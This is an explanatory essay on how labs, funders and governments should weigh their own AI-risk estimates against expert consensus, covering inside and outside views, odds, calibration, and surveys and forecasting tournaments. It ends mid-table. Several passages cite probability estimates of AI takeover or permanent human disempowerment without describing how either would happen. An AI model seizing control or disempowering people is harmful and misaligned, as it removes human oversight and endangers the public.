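# Acting on your own probability estimate when it diverges sharply from expert consensus on AI

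## What does it mean to act on your own estimate against expert opinion?

People who build, fund or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often have to act on a probability, and their own estimate is sometimes far from the one most other informed people would give. Suppose an AI lab plans to release a new model next week. Its staff have tested the model for a month and put the chance that the release leads to serious harm at 20%. The lab has also asked outside experts, whose median estimate is 1%. The lab would probably release the model if it acted on the experts' estimate, but if it acted on its own, it would probably hold the model back and lose money and perhaps its lead.

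Labs now face decisions much like this one. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of the two labs no longer think it is safe to release their most powerful models. Two months earlier, Google had withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

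### Inside view and outside view

The staff in the example reached 20% by considering what the model did in tests, which misuses the safeguards caught, and what a determined attacker might try next. This is an inside view, an estimate based on one's own understanding of how the particular case works. An outside view is based on the record of similar cases or on what other informed people think.

The distinction goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) separated "singular" information, evidence about the case in hand, from "distributional" information, knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. They argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and that one result is the planning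 fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each leave a 40% chance of at least one, and a planner who goes through the plan step by step tends to miss this. Someone who asks how long such buildings usually take gets an estimate that already reflects these delays, without having to imagine them.

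Kahneman learned this in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. He recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year he had everyone write down privately how much longer the draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, and he rated this team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took another eight years, though Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and rests the case for the outside view on general grounds. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) later applied the idea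 to business and attributed over-optimistic forecasts to an inside view that ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

With AI it is often unclear which past cases to consult. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some problems have almost no distributional information, such as predicting when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia. A narrow class of similar cases resembles the case at hand more closely but may contain nothing as extreme, while a broad class offers more data but a looser comparison. The lab could compare its model with its own earlier releases, with new technologies in general, or with other products that frightened their makers, and each class would give a different number. The forum post *Model Combination and Adjustment* uses the term "reference class tennis" for the argument that tends to follow, in which each side insists on the class that suits it.

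The terms have also drifted in meaning. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed things people around him meant by "outside view", including trend lines, deference to expert surveys, gut priors and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a class of past cases, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his outside-view and inside-view lists. He wanted people to drop both terms, but the broad sense does little harm if the speaker makes clear whether the number is based on a record of cases or a body of opinion.

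In the lab's case, the 1% is a consensus estimate, which summarizes many informed opinions, such as a survey median, a forecasting aggregate or a market price. Each expert may have reached her answer by taking an inside view. The experts may also disagree more than the word "consensus" suggests. If the lab asked 101 experts and took the median, thirty of them could have answered 20% or more and the median could still be 1%. The textbook team shows that a consensus can itself be an inside view. Only one member knew the record of similar teams, and that record contradicted the team's consensus.

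### Impressions and all-things-considered estimates

The lab now has two numbers and must decide what it believes itself. In 2008 Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion a person holds before factoring in the opinions of others. Finney (2008) responded by asking readers for one in *Naming beliefs*. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", according to *Independent impression*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. A year later Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that people explicitly distinguish their "impressions" from their "beliefs", which they form by also treating the impressions of others as evidence.

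An impression is the probability that a person's own reasoning supports. That reasoning can include other people's arguments that the person has heard and weighed, but not the mere fact that those people hold the view. An all-things-considered estimate also takes that fact into account. Suppose the lab thinks the outside experts are competent and suspects they noticed something its staff missed, so it lowers its estimate from 20% to 8%. Its all-things-considered estimate is now 8%, but its impression is still 20%.

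An impression can be based on an outside view. Fox could have formed his entirely from the record of other teams, without deferring to anyone in the room. The line between impression and belief is also blurrier than the terms suggest, as the economist Robin Hanson objected at the time. If one person has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia and another dimly remembers doing so years ago, it is unclear which of them has an impression. The lab's 20% surely also contains a good deal of borrowed opinion, in the threat scenarios its staff chose to test and in the scores they learned to treat as alarming.

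Still, "acting on your own estimate" can mean acting on the estimate you held before considering expert opinion or the one you hold afterward. A lab that acts on 20% without considering what it can learn from the experts' disagreement is ignoring evidence. A lab that moves to 8% after considering their opinion still disagrees with them. A lab can also consider their opinion and stay at 20%, but it needs a good reason for giving that opinion so little weight. Theories of peer disagreement address how far a person should move, where a peer is someone as likely as you to be right on a question before either of your answers is known.

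### Probability, odds and calibration

The gap between 1% and 20% is 19 percentage points, the same as the gap between 45% and 64%, but the first gap is much larger, as the odds show. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so the odds ratio is about 25. For 64% and 45%, the odds are 64 to 36 and 45 to 55, and the ratio is only about 2.

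The ratio matters because it measures how much evidence separates the two positions. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. For example, if a safety test raises an alarm for 50 in 100 dangerous models and 2 in 100 harmless ones, one alarm raises a person's estimate that a model is dangerous from 1% to 20%. An alarm from a much less accurate test, which flags the same share of dangerous models but 23 in 100 harmless ones, is enough to raise an estimate from 45% to 64%. So a lab that estimates 20% and respects the experts who estimate 1% should be able to point to evidence about as strong as an alarm from the first test, or explain how the experts misread the evidence available to everyone.

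The same arithmetic applies when the lab's estimate is lower than the experts'. If the lab put the risk at 1% and the median expert put it at 20%, the ratio would again be 25, and the lab would need an equally strong explanation for its lower estimate. Some people who disagree with expert opinion on AI expect less danger or slower progress than the experts do, while others expect more danger or faster progress.

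When an event happens only once, a probability for it can be right or wrong only in a loose sense. Over many forecasts, though, observers can check calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 of the events she gives a 20% chance will happen. But a forecaster who gives the average rate of rain every day of the year is also well calibrated, and her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Tournaments therefore often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. If the lab goes ahead with the release and nothing goes wrong, its 20% forecast of serious harm scores 0.04 and the experts' 1% forecast scores 0.0001. If serious harm follows, the lab scores 0.64 and the experts score 0.98.

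One release without harm is only weak evidence against the lab's estimate, because the lab itself gave that outcome an 80% probability. Ten releases of similar risk would be more informative. If the true risk were 20% each time, all ten would pass without harm only 11% of the time, compared with 90% of the time if it were 1%. A lab that must decide next week doesn't have such a record, which is one reason to look at how the people on each side have done on other questions.

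Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The name comes from a contest that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011, with more than 200 questions on matters such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting Tournaments* how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. Each year they grouped the top 2% of their forecasters into elite teams. Sceptics expected these forecasters to fall back towards the average, as they would if their earlier success had been luck, but they did not. However, the organisers chose the 2% cutoff, and nothing suggests a natural break in ability at that point.

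It is doubtful whether this skill extends to AI risk. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another, but adds that specialists are often poor forecasters even in their own field. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that good generalists could match specialists on some tasks, but worried that they could not do so on highly technical questions about AI. The participants wanted people who know both the danger in question and the state of AI, and such people are very scarce. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, cautions that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.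 The lab's "median outside expert" might therefore have given a quite different estimate if the lab had consulted other experts.

### What to believe, what to say and what to do

If the lab settles on 8%, it still has to decide what to tell the public, and there is a case for announcing its original 20%. Gertler (2018), in *Share Impressions Before Credences*, points out that people who update before they speak repeat their listeners' own views back to them. An outside expert who updates on the lab's 8% is partly updating on her own 1%, which the lab has already factored in, so she moves less than she should. Kahneman's slips of paper guarded against the same problem. The honest course is probably to publish both numbers and label them, since a lab that announces 20% but acts as though the risk were 8% will look either alarmist or reckless.

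It should also publish numbers. Tetlock and colleagues observe that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, and a warning that vague can never turn out wrong. Even a precise warning may not persuade people. *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a public suspicion that AI companies are boasting when they talk about dangerous models.

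The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) uses the example of a doctor to show how action differs from belief. Her colleagues cannot agree whether a patient needs surgery or should stay on medication. She can reasonably suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to treat the patient, and if she deliberates for days, she has in effect chosen against surgery for those days. The lab is in the same position. It can admit that it has no idea whether 1% or 20% is nearer the truth, but next week it will still either release the model or not. Restricted access, which Google chose for Gemini 4 Argon, adds an option, but the lab still has to choose. Holding the model back is not a neutral default either. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Liu said that keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee that it is safe.

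Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as the probability. The stakes set an action threshold, the probability above which acting has a higher expected value than not acting. If the threshold for delaying this release is 0.5%, the lab and the experts should both want a delay, and if it is 30%, both should want the release, so in either case their disagreement over the probability doesn't affect the decision. The choice of estimate matters only when the threshold falls between the estimates. At a threshold of 10%, for instance, the lab should delay if it uses its own impression and release if it uses its all-things-considered estimate. People can also believe an estimate and still not act on it. Kahneman's team heard the odds, found no fault with them, argued for a few minutes and went back to writing the book.

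### Labs, funders and governments

How much weight a 20% estimate deserves depends partly on who made it. The *Disagreement* entry lists what makes one person more likely than another to be right, including evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. By these criteria, a lab is better placed than its outside critics in some ways and worse placed in others. It has test results that they have never seen, so part of the gap between 20% and 1% may vanish once it shares them. It also earns money from releases, fears its competitors and may enjoy a reputation for building frighteningly powerful things, and these motives bias its estimate in different directions. People within a lab also disagree. Liu reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have feared that their own leaders may put profit before safety, so "the lab's estimate" may just be the estimate of whoever makes the final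 decision. If that person underestimates the risk and releases the system, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision.

A philanthropic funder usually knows less about a model than the lab that built it, and has less to gain from the model's release. It can back a minority view with a small part of its budget while other funders back other views. If it is wrong, it has mostly wasted its own money, though a large funder can also draw a whole field's researchers into the same mistake. Outsiders rarely challenge its estimate, because the people best placed to criticise it are often hoping for a grant.

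Governments can make a lab hand over its test results, and they can consult experts who aren't paid by any company. They can also forbid the release for every lab, including those whose staff think the risk is negligible. A government that expects more danger than the experts do can therefore harm a whole industry and its customers if it is wrong. If it wrongly expects less, it can leave the public exposed to a risk that most experts wanted it to reduce. Officials may find this second mistake easier to make because it requires no action.

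## How far apart are current estimates of AI risk and progress?

The most useful record of what informed people expect from AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed roughly once a month since June 2025. The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

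Each question comes with background figures and a rule, fixed in advance, for judging the outcome. For a date or a quantity, panellists typically give a middle value, which they think is as likely to be too high as too low, and a lower and upper value to show their uncertainty. The institute pays more for accurate forecasts, using scoring rules in the same family as the Brier score, but nobody will soon be paid for an accurate forecast about 2100.

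*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and notes that a fixed panel at least shows when individuals change their minds. LEAP's panellists have changed theirs slightly. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the first survey about where AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages may still be too low if *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is right about the past 18 months.

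The newest reported survey, Wave 10, ran in June and July 2026 and covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel's latest figures for AGI and catastrophe come from the previous two waves.

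### When AGI will arrive

For Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

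The experts' even odds of AGI by 2050 assume that AGI comes this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and don't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, published answers from 59 attendees. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The latest year anyone gave was 2045, earlier than either LEAP median.

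Google DeepMind's leaders expect AGI even sooner. In October, The Free Press Journal (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that chief executive Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. In November, co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

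Sceptics of rapid change often dispute how AI will affect the world rather than when AGI will arrive. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace of its effects. They also don't assume that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence. Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper. Someone could accept both their argument and Hassabis's date, expecting AGI in 2029 and a fairly familiar economy in 2035. The economist Daron Acemoglu is more sceptical about the effects, and argued in 2024 that AI would add only modestly to productivity.

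### How likely a catastrophe is

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in Wave 9 of its survey for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answer for 2100 as 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical work. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median of 5% without either condition. It also introduced a set of four AI models that now make these forecasts automatically, and their median for 2100 was 12.3%.

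The safety leaders' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026).

| Date | Who | Question | Answer |
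|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Median year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Same question | 2047 |
| Feb 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 |
| Oct 2026 | Demis Hassabis | Time until AGI | 2 to 3 years |
| Nov 2026 | Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | 65% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 5% (2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid) |
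| Sept 2026 | Four AI models | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2100 | 12.3% |
| Feb 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Nov 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI takeover within three years | "high risk" |

### Different outcomes under similar names

Few of these answers are to the same question. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a 2% chance of the larger catastrophe by the same year. A lab that announces a 20% risk of "serious harm" could be far above or far below the panel, depending on which event it means.

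In odds, the safety leaders' 25% is about six times LEAP's 5%. Part of that gap comes from their expectations about progress. Most of the safety leaders expect AGI within about ten years, so it may be fairer to compare their estimate with LEAP's 10% forecast for a world of rapid progress, which reduces the ratio to three. The two groups also answered different questions. The safety leaders' question covered every cause, including nuclear war. It also included futures in which AI systems take permanent control but nobody dies, which LEAP's question excluded. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. If half of the 25% consisted of futures in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the comparison would be between 12.5% and 10%, and little disagreement would remain.

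That calculation understates the gap, though. LEAP's question also counts disasters from which humanity recovers, while the safety leaders' question leaves those out, so some of them would have given higher estimates on LEAP's question. Large gaps also remain when everyone answers the same question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports 22 people's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put it at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, a difference in odds of a factor of about 200. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the result doesn't show how common such gaps are, but it does show that differing definitions don't explain all of them.

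Christiano's warning may be the furthest of all from the panel. "High risk" is vague, but if it means only 10%, the odds are about 37 times those implied by LEAP's experts, who gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, over nearly the same period. A takeover would not necessarily kill a tenth of humanity, which would explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. The institute also contrasts its panel with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying he gives a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. But Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something well short of extinction.

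For AGI, the definitions explain less of the gap. The safety leaders were forecasting AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including builders and barbers, and some said their dates would be one to three years earlier for computer work alone. LEAP left out physical work but required success in every remaining occupation, so a single profession that was hard to automate could delay the date. Neither standard is clearly easier to meet, and these differences probably don't explain all of a gap of 17 years or more. Hassabis also uses a strict definition, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg's "Minimal AGI" only has to do the cognitive things that people can typically do. Someone could give that a 65% chance before 2028 and still agree with LEAP about when AI will outperform a professional in the top tenth of every office job.

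### How the wording moves the answer

An autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals shows how far wording alone can shift a forecast. The researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but their date for a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap surprised the survey's organisers.

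The answers about danger were also inconsistent. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others were asked about the same outcome, but only if it came from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. A twofold difference between surveys is therefore weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

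If anything, this effect of wording makes the gap over AGI more convincing. The safety leaders' question was about automating whole roles, which is closer to the wording that produced the 2116 date, while LEAP's was mostly about tasks. If wording had the same effect in 2026, it narrowed the gap between the two groups' dates, which were still far apart.

Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

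Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert in LEAP saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had in fact asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower would still answer 25% if she expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the text in December 2025 to say that experts expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario. One of the paper's authors had defended the original reading, arguing that predicting other people's judgments is an established method and lets the institute reward accuracy on questions with no clear-cut answer. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but the answers are still estimates of a vote share rather than of the probability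 of rapid progress.

The critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. The panel had no slower option. The author replied that panellists were choosing the closest match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". But some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived, so people who gave the same answer may have expected quite different amounts of progress.

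This affects the 2% and 10% catastrophe figures, which are tied to scenarios like these. Multiplying 10% by 23% would be a mistake, and the 5% that the experts gave directly is a better overall number. The 2% may also be going out of date, because it is tied to the slow scenario, in which AI systems rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

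### Who answers

The safety leaders already thought the danger serious enough to work on, as the summit's organisers acknowledged. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to make a career of AI safety, so this selection affects the group's estimates of timing as well as risk. Critics added that the invitations favoured one cluster of opinion within the field. The 25% figure is good evidence of what this community believes, but much weaker evidence of what a typical AI researcher would conclude after studying the question equally hard.

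LEAP has a milder version of the problem. Only 57 of the 1,640 industry people on its lists took part. Staff of the top AI labs fell from 18% of those invited to 8% of those who answered the first survey, while people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, rose from 14% to 28%. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the lab staff and less to the people with effective altruism ties, and the results barely changed. That is some reassurance, but weights can correct only for traits that the institute recorded, and it has no measure of how many people declined because they think forecasting AI is a waste of time. The 2023 survey had the same weakness, since only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied.

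### Whether there is a consensus

LEAP's medians are consensus estimates, but they don't show that the experts agree. Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to uncertainty within each person's forecast. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. The median was 60%, at least 21 percentage points from every forecast in those two groups.

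These divisions don't follow professions. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers give similar medians, and superforecasters are usually close to them. So a government can't tell from experts' professions which of them to believe, and would learn little by adding economists to a panel of engineers. Superforecasters also disagree among themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by 2030, while the top quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60%. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

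Estimates of extinction risk vary even more. In the institute's 2022 tournament for specialists and superforecasters, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered exactly zero. The safety leaders' answers to their own question ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest matched the median expert's answer in LEAP.

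A lab or government that disagrees with the median should therefore find out how many of the experts share its estimate. If a quarter of a panel does, it is taking a side in an open dispute and can ask those experts for their reasons. If nobody does, it needs to have evidence that the whole panel lacks or to have found a mistake that the whole panel has made.

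## How accurate have experts and dissenters been about AI?

Since 2022, most forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low, and people who expected faster progress have usually been more accurate. Their record is a good reason to take their next forecast of progress seriously. It is a much weaker reason to accept their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because the largest study of the question found no link between the accuracy of people's forecasts over a few years and their beliefs about the distant future.

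### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That study began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, over periods from a couple of years to the end of the century. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

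Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then compared notes in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, which the organisers later merged so that the two groups had to argue with each other. For the long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. This discourages careless answers, but a participant who shares everyone else's mistake still scores well.

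The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 12%. Their estimates for human extinction caused by AI were 0.38% and 3%. The specialists' odds were about six times the superforecasters' on the first question and about eight times on the second. Only about 30 AI specialists answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters, so the specialists' median could have moved noticeably if a few of them had changed their minds.

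Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. This is easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were weighing each other's evidence by Bayes' rule. They may have felt freer to look for such evidence on questions whose answers would never embarrass them. In support of this, Karger and colleagues point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

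That doesn't show they were wrong about 2100. Someone can expect a few quiet years followed by great danger without contradicting herself, but then the early questions can't test her forecast of danger. The superforecasters were just as reluctant to change their minds, so the same suspicion applies to them. Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation. They said most participants knew little about AI and thought in 2022 that its recent progress was mostly hype.

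### What happened to the short-run forecasts

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four concerned AI benchmarks, which are fixed tests used to compare models. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's top school-age mathematicians, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

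| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, but the superforecasters' were lower. The specialists gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results on the four benchmarks are far from independent, since they all depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022. Multiplying the four ratios, which would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, therefore greatly overstates the evidence. It is more sensible to count the results as one large surprise and use a ratio nearer 4 than 65.

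Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Some of the AI specialists' success may come from a common tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own subject.

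Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat extending the trend. A lab and its outside experts should probably both check the trend line before they argue about whose judgment is better.

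The Forecasting Research Institute also sorted participants into quarters by their short-run accuracy and compared each quarter's estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, for AI and for the other threats. The test had only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so it could have missed a modest correlation. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and specialists at 9%.

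### Newer forecasts of AI's abilities

LEAP's panellists made their first forecasts in 2025, when they could already see how badly earlier forecasters had done on mathematics. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030.

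Panellists who gave low estimates noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years, and that the Olympiad tests known techniques in an afternoon. One cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Panellists who gave high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and its partners were close to solving one, within a year or a year and a half.

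In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a proof that computers can check. Hassabis probably had this problem in mind, so his forecast was about two months late and credited the wrong company. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

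Even so, LEAP's 10% for 2027 may score well, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says it is, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of LEAP's work, noticed this and gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that such details let him move his forecast almost to zero. He will probably be right about 2027 for a reason unrelated to AI, and we can't tell how much the same rule influenced the panel's 10%. The question's criteria also include whether the AI's contribution could have come about without AI, and Williams reports that mathematicians are still checking a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

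The two-year rule doesn't explain other forecasters' errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. LEAP's superforecasters later gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People with inside access did no better. OpenAI ran its unreleased model on all six remaining problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026)).

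The panel also forecast AI models' time horizons, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected the best model to manage three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that one did so in April. That spring LEAP asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks equally reliably. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd himself forecast six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. If the horizon doubled from three hours to six between April and the end of 2026, the same pace would take it past eight hours in spring 2027. The experts'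 median date therefore implied a sharp slowdown, which they may not have intended.

People who expected rapid progress did better on short-run questions, as a survey by the website AI Digest shows. At the start of 2025, it collected forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction above 10%. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

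| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
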